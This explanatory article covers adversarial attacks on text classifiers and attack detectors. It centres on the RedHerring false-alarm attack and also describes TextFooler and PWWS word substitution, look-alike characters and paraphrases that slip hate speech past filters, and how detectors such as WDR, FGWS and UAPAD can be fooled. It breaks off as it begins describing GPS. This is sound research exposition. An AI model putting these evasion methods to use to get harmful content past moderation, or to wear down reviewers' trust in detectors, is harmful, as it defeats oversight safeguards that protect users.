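# Three success conditions for adversarial text: keeping the classifier's label, keeping human-perceived meaning, and triggering a detector

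## Text classifiers, attack detectors and human reviewers

Adversarial text is text altered so that a program misjudges it while people still read it much as before. The program is usually a text classifier, such as a spam filter, and the attacker usually wants it to give a wrong answer. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a newer kind of adversarial text that leaves the classifier's answer correct and instead targets an attack detector, a separate program that can run beside the classifier to catch altered text. The detector raises an alarm even though the classifier has plainly made no mistake, so the person who reviews the alarm may conclude that the detector is unreliable.

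### Labels and confidence

A text classifier is a model that assigns one label from a fixed set to a text. A sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A news classifier might have four labels (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and a simple hate-speech filter has two, hateful and not hateful. The classifier gives each possible label a confidence between 0 and 1 and assigns the label with the highest confidence.

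With only two labels, a classifier is correct if its confidence in the right label is above 0.5, whether by a wide margin or a narrow one. Rusert's examples include two film reviews, each with one word added, that a small language model called ALBERT labelled correctly. Its confidence in the correct label was 0.93 for a review that praised a film's "clever and unexpected twists" and 0.58 for one that called a film's treatment of its subject passionate "if somewhat heavily flawed". A much smaller drop in confidence would change the label of the second review.

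Commercial filters have the same kind of output. OpenAI's moderation service for software developers covers harms such as hate, harassment and violence. For each harm, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1, so it is in effect a set of two-label classifiers. In its documentation, OpenAI suggests using the scores for purposes such as human-review queues, and tells developers not to treat them as an automatic decision to block.

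### Attacks that flip the label

A label-flipping attack begins with a text that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker makes small changes (perturbations) until the classifier gives a wrong label, and tries to preserve the meaning. Rusert gives the example of a favourable review, "a good film that must have baffled the folks in the marketing department". Replacing "good" with "unspoiled" changes the classifier's label from positive to negative. The new sentence is clumsy, but few readers would take it for a complaint. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, point out that such an attack presupposes a correct starting label, since nobody has a reason to alter a hateful post that the filter already lets through.

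Attackers can change characters, words or whole sentences. At the character level, they misspell a word or swap in look-alike letters. An example reproduced by Chai and colleagues replaces three letters of "trash" with near-identical ones from other character sets, including Cyrillic and Cherokee, so the word looks the same to a reader but the program receives different symbols. At the word level, attackers insert, delete or replace words, as in the "unspoiled" example. At the sentence level, they rewrite the whole sentence. For example, "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today", which the hate-speech filter passes. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes word-level changes as the most common threat to working systems because they combine a strong effect on the classifier with a fair chance of going unnoticed. RedHerring is also a word-level attack.

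*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known method of searching for word substitutions that change a classifier's label. The program deletes each word of the text in turn and ranks the words by how much their deletion changes the classifier's confidence. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries synonyms. If one flips the label, the search ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the synonym that most lowers confidence in the true label and moves on to the next word.

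Small edits can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. BERT, then among the strongest language models, correctly classified 90.9% of a sample of long film reviews, but only 13.6% after TextFooler changed about 6% of the words. On short reviews, where each word is a bigger share of the text, TextFooler had to change about 17% of the words to cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Character changes can do as much damage. In one experiment that Chai and colleagues cite, look-alike and invisible characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. For rewritten sentences, they give success rates of 90.7% against one hate-speech model and 15.7% against a misinformation model, so an attack's success is hard to predict just from whether it changes characters, words or sentences.

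Newer filters are not much more robust than BERT, which dates from 2018. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a 96.5% success rate for TextFooler against a moderation classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) write in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* that perturbations can reduce the accuracy of leading toxicity classifiers to nearly zero.

### Why a site adds a detector

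One way to make a classifier harder to fool is to train it on altered texts with their correct labels. Zhu and colleagues give two drawbacks: this training takes a lot of computing power, and it can make the classifier worse at ordinary text. Other defences leave the classifier unchanged but are slow because they query it many times for each post. An attack detector is a separate program that checks whether somebody has altered a text to mislead the classifier. A company can add one to an existing filter without retraining the classifier. The detector outputs either "attack", which is called an alarm, or "no attack". Many detectors work by making small changes to the text and measuring how the classifier's confidence shifts.

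Rusert assumes a website where a classifier screens each new post before a detector does. The site may immediately reject posts that fail the classifier's screening. Posts that pass go to the detector, and only those it flags go to a human moderator, here called the reviewer, who sees the text, the classifier's label and the detector's verdict.

The order saves work because a detector that queries the classifier several times per post doesn't have to run on all of them. Detectors also make mistakes, so a reviewer checks the posts they flag. If the site rejected all flagged posts automatically, users whose harmless posts kept disappearing would grow frustrated.

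Suppose a spammer uses a label-flipping attack. The classifier labels the post "not spam", the detector flags it as an attack, and the reviewer sees an advertisement for pills. The detector has correctly flagged a post that the classifier mislabeled. The arrangement depends on most flagged posts being like this one.

### Counting alarms

A true positive is an alarm on a text that should trigger the detector, and a false positive is an alarm on a text that should not. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of texts that should not trigger the detector.

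Suppose a detector receives 1,100 posts in a day, of which 100 are label-flipping attacks and 1,000 are ordinary. It flags 80 of the attacks (true positives) and 50 of the ordinary posts (false positives), so its false positive rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. But 50 of the 130 posts in the reviewer's queue, or 38%, are harmless. If the false positive rate rose to 50%, the queue would grow to 580 posts and 86% of them would be harmless, although the detector would still catch 80 attacks.

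Rusert counts an alarm on a RedHerring text as a false positive. That is open to argument, since somebody did alter the text.

### What the attacker can observe

How hard it is to build adversarial text depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the design of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing of this and can only submit texts and read the output, as an ordinary user can. The output may be the label alone or the label with confidence scores. Scores make the search much easier because the attacker can see that a change has moved the classifier in the desired direction even when the label has not yet flipped. TextFooler relies on these scores, and on long film reviews it sent BERT an average of 1,134 queries per text.

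Rusert assumes that the attacker has black-box access to both the classifier and the detector, including their labels and scores. This is realistic enough for the classifier if the site uses a commercial service that anybody can query. It is less realistic for the detector, because somebody who posts on a website would normally learn at most whether the post appeared, and has no obvious way to see the detector's score. An attacker might instead practise on a copy of a published detector, but the attack would then also have to work on the site's detector.

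### Why anybody would want false alarms

A false-alarm attack (the general name used here for attacks such as RedHerring) benefits the attacker only later, through what the company does about its detector. The classifier still gives the true label, so the attack itself does not get any forbidden posts past it.

Rusert gives the example of a spammer whose messages are blocked by a company's spam filter. The spammer gets through with label-flipping attacks until the company adds an attack detector and a reviewer to check its alarms. The spammer then sends messages that are not spam but are worded to set off the detector. The classifier correctly labels them "not spam", the detector raises an alarm, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong and approves them. After enough of these false alarms, the reviewers trust the detector less. The company may then switch it off, which lets the spammer return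 to label-flipping attacks. Or it may pay for a new or retrained detector, against which the spammer can repeat the attack until the company decides that detectors are not worth their cost. Even if the company keeps using detectors, its reviewers have spent time on harmless messages.

Each step is plausible, but the scenario is hypothetical. The attacker would also need patience and many texts, since a handful of odd alarms would go unnoticed among the detector's ordinary mistakes.

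Rusert's other example, about hate speech, fits the assumed pipeline badly. The attacker alters a hateful post so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still labels the post hateful. The moderators, who can see that the classifier is right, lose time and trust. But a site with this pipeline can reject a post as soon as the classifier labels it hateful, in which case the detector would never receive it and no reviewer would see both outputs. The example works only if the site runs both programs on every post or also sends rejected posts to review. This problem does not affect Rusert's experiments, which record both programs' outputs on the same texts and use film reviews and news items, where no label is a reason for rejection.

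The idea of attacking a warning system through its false alarms is much older than text detectors. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, tested it on Snort, a program that raises an alarm when network traffic matches a known pattern of attack. They wrote a tool that could forge traffic to match nearly all of Snort's rules and trigger several hundred different alarms, a technique they called "squealing". In the variant closest to Rusert's, the intruder keeps triggering one alarm until the administrator learns to dismiss it, then uses the same activity for a real break-in. Stick, a cruder tool of the time, flooded the system with 450 imitation attacks within two seconds. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later included such attacks in a general scheme. Integrity attacks get hostile material past a system, while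 availability attacks disrupt its normal use, usually through false positives, and users who notice the system failing may lose confidence and abandon it. (They also describe a "red herring attack" from 2006, which shares only its name with Rusert's and plants misleading features in the data from which a virus detector learns.) Availability attacks on a system's learning component were still uncommon in 2010 when the attacker could not tamper with its training, and Barreno and colleagues suspected that attackers had easier ways to cause disruption.

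## The three conditions and what each failure looks like

A false-alarm attack starts from an ordinary text X. The attacker turns it into an altered text X' and submits that. Write f(X') for the label that the classifier gives the altered text, g(X') for the detector's verdict, and y_true for the label that people gave the original. Rusert sets three conditions, and the attack works only if all of them hold at once:

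- Alarm condition: g(X') = ATTACK. The detector flags the altered text.
- Label condition: f(X') = y_true. The classifier gives the altered text its true label.
- Meaning condition: people understand X' as they understood X.

Rusert writes the label condition as f(X) = y_true, where X is the original text. As written, this only requires the classifier to have been right before the attack, so no alteration could violate it. He must have meant f(X') = y_true, where X' is the altered text, because his attack rechecks the classifier's label after trying each new word and his experiments measure accuracy on the altered texts.

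The review that praised a film's "clever and unexpected twists" meets all three conditions. In the original, the twists make the formula "feel fresh", and the attack changes this to "feel more fresh". ALBERT correctly labels the altered review positive (0.93), and the detector reports an attack with 0.80 confidence. Few readers would think the reviewer's opinion of the film had changed.

### The true label and the earlier label

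Keeping the true label is the same as keeping the label the classifier gave the original text only if the classifier labeled that text correctly.

Suppose the classifier had wrongly labelled the original "feel fresh" review negative. If it also labelled the "more fresh" version negative, the attack would fail the label condition even though the label hadn't changed. A reviewer would see praise labelled as a complaint, next to an alarm, and would think the detector had caught something. If the added word instead changed the label to positive, the attack would meet the label condition. The reviewer never sees the earlier label, so they judge the detector by whether the new label matches the true one.

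*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out the same ambiguity in research on label-flipping attacks. Let O(X) be the true label of X, meaning the label a competent reader would give it. Some researchers count an attack as successful if the classifier's label changes, f(X') ≠ f(X). Others require the new label to differ from the original text's true label, f(X') ≠ O(X). The paper recommends requiring it to differ from the altered text's true label, f(X') ≠ O(X'). The three tests agree if the classifier was right about X and the alteration didn't change the true label. Otherwise they can disagree. For example, if a classifier always matches human judgment, no attack on it can succeed by the recommended test, but any alteration that changes the true label counts as a successful attack by the other two.

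The recommended test is also the hardest to run. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) note in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs, so they use the original's label. Rusert does this too, since his y_true comes from the dataset and is therefore O(X). That label is right for X' only if the alteration has not changed what the label should be. A different problem is that a text the classifier already mislabels counts as a successful attack without any change, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) observes.

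Rusert's account is not consistent on this point. His program accepts an added word if it triggers the detector and "keeps the classifier's label the same", which should preserve the label the classifier gave the original text. But his results for DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on a set of short film reviews don't all fit this rule. DistilBERT labelled only 55.7% of the original reviews correctly, little better than guessing. When he aimed the attack at a detector called WDR, accuracy on the altered reviews was still 55.7%, as one would expect if every review kept its earlier label. When he aimed it at either of two other detectors, accuracy rose to 84.9%, so at least 29% of the reviews must have gone from a wrong label to the right one.

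The acceptance rule can't produce that. If no candidate word satisfies the rule, the program adds the one that most affects the detector's score and moves on. Rusert mentions no check on the label at that step, so some labels could change. But unchecked changes would make some correct labels wrong as well as correct some wrong ones. It seems more likely that the program compared the classifier's output with the true label in those runs.

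Rusert also ran the attack without the label condition, aiming only at the detector. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, with ALBERT as the classifier and WDR as the detector, this lowered the classifier's accuracy from 84.8% to 82.3%, while the full attack raised it to 93.0%. WDR wrongly flagged nearly all the reviews in both cases, so the label condition did not make the attack less effective against the detector here. Most of the difference in accuracy between the two attacks came from reviews that the classifier had originally mislabelled. Correcting these labels helps the attacker because an alarm on a mislabelled review makes the detector appear to work.

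### The eight outcomes

Each condition can hold or fail, which gives eight combinations. The table shows all eight for the "fresh" review, which people labeled positive in its original form. The added word is "more" where the meaning condition holds and "less" where it fails, because "less" turns the praise into a complaint. Only the first row is a real result. On the site that Rusert describes, reviewers receive only flagged texts, so the rows without an alarm show what somebody would conclude if they happened to check the post anyway.

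| Meaning (added word) | Classifier's label | Alarm | What a reviewer who sees only X' would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept ("more") | Positive | Yes | The classifier is right and the detector has raised a false alarm. The attack has worked. |
| Kept ("more") | Positive | No | Nothing is wrong. |
| Kept ("more") | Negative | Yes | The classifier made a mistake and the detector caught it. The detector did its job. |
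| Kept ("more") | Negative | No | The classifier made a mistake and the detector missed it. |
| Changed ("less") | Positive | Yes | The classifier has mistaken a complaint for praise, so it looks unreliable and the alarm looks justified. |
| Changed ("less") | Positive | No | The classifier has mistaken a complaint for praise and the detector missed it. |
| Changed ("less") | Negative | Yes | The classifier is right about a complaint and the detector has raised a false alarm. |
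| Changed ("less") | Negative | No | Nothing is wrong. This looks like an ordinary unfavourable review. |

The table records how an alarm looks to the reviewer, not whether an alarm on an altered text is really a mistake.

If the classifier's label changes and the detector raises an alarm, the reviewer sees the kind of case the company bought the detector to catch, and trusts the detector more. If the label changes and the detector raises no alarm, the attacker has carried out a successful label-flipping attack. That may suit a spammer, but it doesn't discredit the detector, because nobody sees a false alarm.

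The effect of a change in meaning depends on whether the new meaning calls for a different label, which makes it less simple than Rusert suggests. He writes that if the alarm and label conditions hold but the meaning changes, the reviewer may come to distrust the classifier instead of the detector, or may decide that the detector is right. This fits the "less fresh" review with a positive label, but many changes of meaning don't affect which label is right. In another of Rusert's examples, the attack turned "the performances are immaculate" into "the performances are generally immaculate". The classifier still labelled the review positive (0.83) and the detector raised an alarm (0.66). Someone comparing the two versions could fairly object that the praise had become weaker, but a reviewer who sees only the altered version sees a favourable review with the right label and an alarm for no apparent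 reason.

When the classifier labels the "less fresh" review negative, the reviewer also sees a correct label and a pointless alarm, just as in a successful attack. By the formal definition, though, the attack fails two conditions because it keeps neither the original meaning nor the original label.

So a reviewer can check only whether the label fits the text on the screen and whether the text looks tampered with, not whether it has kept its original meaning. Keeping the meaning still helps the attacker on both counts. The attacker knows that the old label is still the true one, and the text is more likely to read naturally than one that has lost its meaning. Rusert prefers changes to whole words or sentences for a similar reason. Odd characters inside a word would make the tampering obvious, and the detector's alarm would then look justified even if the classifier was right.

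An attacker who only wants false alarms could in principle drop the original and write any sensible text that the classifier labels correctly and the detector flags. Starting from an existing text with a known label is mainly a convenience. It lets a program run the search without a person reading each result, and lets researchers score the attack.

### Fickle and obstinate examples

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls the usual kind of adversarial text fickle and its less familiar counterpart obstinate. Both are made by slightly editing a text X that the classifier labels correctly, so f(X) = O(X).

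Label-flipping attacks produce fickle examples, in which the edit changes the classifier's label but not the true label, so f(X') ≠ f(X) and O(X') = O(X). In an obstinate example, the edit changes the true label but the classifier still outputs its original label, so f(X') = f(X) and O(X') ≠ O(X).

Chen and her co-authors illustrate fickle and obstinate examples with BERT, used to detect duplicate questions. The first question is "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the second asks for the main difference between digital and analog. BERT correctly labels them duplicates with 92% confidence. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in the first question produces a fickle example, because BERT's label changes to non-duplicate although a person would still see the same question. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" instead produces an obstinate example, because the first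 question now asks for the opposite of the second, but BERT still labels them duplicates and its confidence rises to 98%.

The distinction predates these names. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested dialogue systems with one set of edits that should not change the output and another set that should.

A false-alarm attack changes only the detector's output g, from no attack to attack. Since f(X') = f(X) and O(X') = O(X), a classifier that was right about the original still agrees with people about the altered text. The result is therefore neither a fickle nor an obstinate example, because both require the classifier to disagree with people about the altered text.

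Better classifiers therefore don't prevent this attack. A classifier that always agreed with human readers would have no fickle or obstinate examples, but an attacker could still trigger the detector used with it. The attack would even be easier, because any edit that kept the text's meaning would also keep its label. Rusert likewise expects stronger classifiers to make his attack easier.

### Why resisting synonym swaps can make a model obstinate

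Most defences target fickle examples. Chen and colleagues suspected that these defences might make models more obstinate, and tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training. In their main dataset, MNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

They trained the models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training and leaves the correct answer unchanged. They then attacked each model in two ways. The synonym attack could replace any number of words, and succeeded if the model's answer changed. The antonym attack could replace one word with its opposite, and succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same. They left pairs with the answer "neither" out of the antonym attack because an antonym often wouldn't change that answer.

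For BERT, the training cut the success rate of synonym attacks from about 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from about 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the success rate fell from 31% to 10% for synonym attacks and rose from 56% to 67% for antonym attacks. For BERT on the question-pair task, it fell from 21% to 5% for synonym attacks and rose from 45% to 50% for antonym attacks. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

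The increase is real but modest, and antonym attacks already worked more than half the time before this training. The absolute rates are less certain than the increase. Chen and colleagues counted an unchanged answer as a failure, assuming that the antonym had changed the right answer, but they acknowledge that sometimes it doesn't. For example, if "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" becomes "the weather is bad, we should go out and have fun", the sentence still implies that we should do something outdoors. This flaw affects the figures from both before and after training.

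*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on images, explains this. To make a classifier robust, a developer picks a measure of distance between inputs and trains the classifier to give the same label to everything within a certain distance of each training example. This is safe only if all those inputs have the same true label as the example.

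Let ε* be the distance from X to the nearest input with a different true label. If the developer trains the classifier to keep its label within a distance larger than ε*, it learns to keep the label on some inputs where it is no longer true, and these become obstinate examples. If the distance is smaller, the classifier may still be fickle on harmless changes beyond it. These goals conflict because a harmless change can lie further from X than a meaningful one. For example, a faithful paraphrase may alter ten words, while replacing "difference" with "sameness" changes the meaning by altering only one.

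Computers often measure the distance between texts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, built so that similar meanings lie close together. But opposites such as "great" and "bad" can also end up close together because they appear in similar sentences, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a similar meaning. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure without this fault is as hard as building a classifier that always matches human judgment. With such a measure, one could label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

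They demonstrated the problem on pictures of handwritten digits, which they altered until people read them as different digits. One classifier they tested was mathematically proven to label 87% of test digits correctly despite any change up to a certain size. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had edited by hand within that limit, it agreed with human readers only 12% of the time. The proof was still correct, because it guaranteed that the classifier would keep giving the original label, which people no longer thought was right. On altered digits that people had relabelled, an undefended classifier agreed with them 51% of the time, while five robust ones agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

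This is relevant to false-alarm attacks, although Rusert did not test classifiers trained this way. A classifier that keeps its label under small edits should make the label condition easier to meet, which helps an attacker who preserves the meaning but hurts one who carelessly reverses it. Such a classifier would still label the "less fresh" review positive, so the alarm would look justified, whereas a classifier that responded to the change in meaning would label it negative, and the alarm would look false.

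### How general the trade-off is

Training against synonym swaps doesn't always make antonym attacks more successful. Chen and colleagues also tried A2T, a more traditional method that trains the model on altered texts from an actual attack. With BERT on MNLI, it cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 37% to 22% and left that of antonym attacks at about 57%. On the question pairs, antonym attack success fell from 45% to 36%. With RoBERTa, it rose by one or two points. A2T protected against synonym attacks much less than SAFER did, so the side effect may appear only when training pushes hard for stable labels. Consistent with this, when they ran SAFER with smaller batches of training examples, synonym attacks succeeded even less often and antonym attacks more often.

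The effect also depends on the kind of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a "not" instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER made BERT more likely to wrongly keep its label on the question pairs but had no significant effect on MNLI.

Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit. For each training text X, a program makes a version with synonyms, X_s, and a version with an antonym, X_a. If d is the distance between two texts in the model's internal representation and m is a chosen margin, the training adds the penalty

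max(0, d(X, X_s) + m − d(X, X_a)).

The penalty disappears only when the antonym version is at least m further from the original than the synonym version is. In effect, the model learns a better measure of distance. With BERT on MNLI, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 57% (56% elsewhere in the paper) to 34% and that of synonym attacks from 36% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. SAFER had cut the success rate of synonym attacks to 11%, so the balanced method trades some protection against fickle examples for more against obstinate ones.

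*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies a similar idea to the models that score a chatbot's answers during its training. It trains these models on pairs of answers that differ in quality and on pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, which are labelled as ties. Training on both kinds of pairs produced more robust models than training on the first kind alone.

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and later work bears on the trade-off only indirectly. The closest thing to a new training result is an extreme case. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about a medical image however the question is worded. When trained for consistency alone, the model learned to give one answer, such as "yes", to every question. Its answer stayed the same even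 when the meaning of the question changed, so it was never fickle but completely obstinate. The training had to reward correct answers as well.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared robust image classifiers with 60 people on pictures built to make such classifiers disagree. Four leading robust classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time, but their average had to be 50% because each picture in that comparison was built so that two of the four chose different labels, and people had to pick one of those two. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67% of the time, while people matched each other 81% of the time. So robust training does not by itself give a classifier human-like categories, but these results don't show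 that it makes the categories less human-like.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found something like the trade-off in how large language models read instructions. They gave six leading models of the time 50 programming problems and edited the wording. After they deleted 90% of the words, the models' programs still passed the original tests about 85% of the time. When they changed a single word to reverse the task, for example by asking for a minimum instead of a maximum, only 54% of the programs stopped passing those tests. The function's name, which often gave away the familiar problem, partly explained both results. With a neutral name, the pass rate after heavy deletion fell to 65%, and the share of programs that responded to the reversal rose to 66%. The renaming changed only the prompt and involved no training. Some programs may have failed the original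 tests because of ordinary mistakes, not because the model followed the new task.

Obstinacy still occurs. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models, for which the study could measure confidence, repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

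## How a detector decides that a text has been attacked

Most attack detectors measure how much a small edit to the text, such as hiding a word, changes the classifier's output. They don't check whether the text makes sense. A large change counts as evidence of an attack, because attacks that flip a text's label tend to produce a text whose label another small edit can flip again.

### Why attacked texts are unstable

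PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) is a label-flipping attack that researchers often use to test detectors. For each word, it looks up synonyms in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. It ranks these replacements by the size of the drop and by how much the classifier relies on the original word, then makes them in that order until the label changes.

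*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the PWWS attack on the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa labelled the original review positive with 99.9% confidence. After PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", RoBERTa labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence.

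The decision boundary is the border between one label and another. With two labels, it lies where the classifier gives each a confidence of 0.5. The original review was far from the boundary. The attack stopped as soon as the review crossed it, so the altered review ended up just on the other side.

A detector that looks only for low confidence can miss an attack, though. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hostile review in which an attack changed "the worst trash" to "the tough trash" and "a sick joke" to "a silly joke". The classifier's raw scores for the altered review correspond to about 98% confidence that it was positive. Yet hiding the single word "tough" restored the negative label, so the review was close to the decision boundary when measured by how many words had to change. In the original review, hiding "worst" left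 the label negative.

Some detectors look only at the text. One uses a language model to measure how improbable the wording is. Zhu and colleagues tested it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and set the threshold to flag 10% of untouched texts. It caught 66% of PWWS attacks on news items and 33% of those on long film reviews. WDR, which measures the classifier's reaction, caught 94% and 93% respectively at the same false positive rate.

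A detector that disturbs a text and measures how the classifier's output changes can wrongly flag unaltered texts, because some of these are unstable too. A review that praises the acting and complains about the plot, for example, may lie near the classifier's decision boundary. Each detector disturbs the text in its own way, so the kinds of text that cause false alarms differ between detectors.

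### Hiding one word at a time: WDR

WDR (word-level differential reaction), the detector that Mosca and colleagues introduced, uses the classifier's raw scores. The classifier calculates its confidences from these scores, which can be positive or negative, and chooses the label with the highest score.

Let y be the label that the classifier gives the whole text X, and let z_c be its raw score for a label c. The detector replaces word i with a marker for an unknown word, runs the classifier on the result, X₋ᵢ, and calculates

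rᵢ = z_y(X₋ᵢ) − max z_c(X₋ᵢ), where the maximum is over all labels c other than y.

The score rᵢ is the original prediction's lead after the word is hidden. If rᵢ is negative, another label now scores higher. Rusert describes rᵢ as the change in the classifier's raw scores, but the formula doesn't subtract any score measured on the full text.

In the original "worst trash" review, the negative label led by 6.89 with no words hidden and by 3.43 with "worst" hidden. In the attacked version, the positive label led by 4.02. Hiding "tough" put the negative label ahead by 3.64, and hiding "silly" put it ahead by 2.75. Hiding "absolutely", which the attack had not changed, left the positive label ahead by 0.79.

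The detector repeats this for every word, sorts the results, and adds zeros so that every list has the same length. It passes the list to a second model, which decides whether the pattern looks like an attack. Mosca and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and trained it on 3,000 film reviews, half of them altered by PWWS. The first three numbers in the sorted list influenced its decisions most. That fits their observation that an attack usually needs to replace only two or three words.

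The second model never receives the words, so it can work on texts and attacks unlike those it was trained on. Mosca and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. After training on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, WDR scored 92.1 on new attacks of the same kind, 94.2 on TextFooler attacks, and 88.0 on BAE attacks, which use a language model to find words that suit the context.

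On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the score for PWWS fell to 74.1. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short text may contain only a few words that matter to the label, "just like adversarial replacements". In the review "a dull film", for example, hiding "dull" leaves the classifier with almost no evidence, so its label could easily change. An unattacked text is therefore most likely to trigger WDR if its label depends on one or two words.

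### Replacing rare words: FGWS

Mozes and colleagues proposed FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions) after noticing that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on long film reviews, the words it removed typically appeared about 1,000 times in the classifier's training texts, while the words it inserted typically appeared about 80 times. Attacks may favor rarer words because a classifier learns less about words that seldom appear in its training texts.

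FGWS reverses the process:

1. It finds every word in the text X whose frequency is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these, it collects WordNet synonyms and words with similar embeddings, and chooses the most frequent candidate. If that is more common than the original word, it makes the replacement.
3. It runs the classifier on the new version, X*, and compares the classifier's confidence in y, the label it gave to X, before and after.

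Writing p_y for that confidence, the detector raises an alarm if

p_y(X) − p_y(X*) > γ.

Rusert set γ to 0.05. Suppose an attacker has turned "a funny comedy with a great cast" into "a jocose comedy with a resplendent cast", and the classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.56. (The confidences here are invented.) FGWS changes "jocose" back to "funny" and "resplendent" to "great", and confidence in the negative label drops to 0.03. The difference is 0.53, far above 0.05, so FGWS flags the text as attacked.

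Suppose somebody posts "a droll comedy set in Munich", and the classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 0.90. FGWS changes the text to "a strange comedy set in Germany", and confidence falls to 0.82. The label is still positive and nobody altered the original post, but FGWS flags it too because the 0.08 drop exceeds the threshold. With a threshold this low, FGWS can flag a text that is far from the decision boundary.

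Real false alarms look much like the second case. In one untouched review shown by Mozes and colleagues, FGWS replaced the skateboarder's name "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music". RoBERTa's confidence that the review was negative fell from 84% to 34%. In another review, which said "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd", FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", presumably because the two words had similar embeddings. Together with other replacements, such as "germany" for "munich", this cut confidence in the positive label from 99% to 50%. Names, places, technical terms and an unusually rich vocabulary can therefore set off FGWS.

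Mozes and colleagues chose γ for each classifier so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of a separate set of untouched texts. In the final test with RoBERTa, it flagged 9.3% of untouched long reviews and 11.4% of untouched short ones. Rusert set γ to 0.05 for every classifier, so his false positive rates could vary more from one classifier to another. He also set δ to 0.9, which probably means the 90th percentile of word frequencies, since Mozes and colleagues chose δ by percentile. If 0.9 were instead the logarithm of a word count, as the original definition of δ suggests, FGWS could replace only words that appeared at most twice in the training texts.

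### Giving every text the same push: UAPAD

*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents UAPAD, which changes the embeddings that the classifier calculates from the words but leaves the words themselves unchanged. It is named after universal adversarial perturbations, fixed lists of numbers that change a classifier's label for most inputs when added to their embeddings.

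Gao and colleagues find such a list, u, without the classifier's training data. They take sentences from an unrelated dataset and adjust their embeddings until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each one. They then adjust u, keeping its overall size fixed, to make the classifier as wrong as possible on all the sentences at once. u is good enough when adding it pushes most of the sentences toward the same label.

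At full strength, u would change the label of ordinary texts as well, so the detector multiplies it by a weight w. It raises an alarm if

f(X + w·u) ≠ f(X),

where f is the classifier's label and X here stands for the text's embeddings. The idea is to choose a push that is strong enough to move an attacked text back across the boundary but too weak to move an ordinary one. The two runs of the classifier can take place at the same time, so the check adds almost no delay.

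The detector's decision depends on the weight. Gao and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 in all their tests, which were on BERT. Rusert chose the weight that gave the highest accuracy for each classifier and dataset, and these weights ranged from 0.2 for ALBERT on several datasets to 1.9 for RoBERTa on long reviews.

UAPAD flags an unattacked text if the classifier has low confidence in its label, regardless of the text's vocabulary. This could happen with a lukewarm review or a news story about the business side of sport. Since u pushes most texts toward one label, ordinary texts with a different label should also be more likely to be flagged.

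UAPAD needs access to the classifier's internals, so a site that rents its classifier from another company may not be able to use it. It also outputs only yes or no, so a reviewer can't tell a narrow decision from a clear one.

### Measuring how far the embedding moves: GPS

The detectors above all measure changes in the classifier's output. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure changes in how the classifier represents the text internally. Their detector has four steps:

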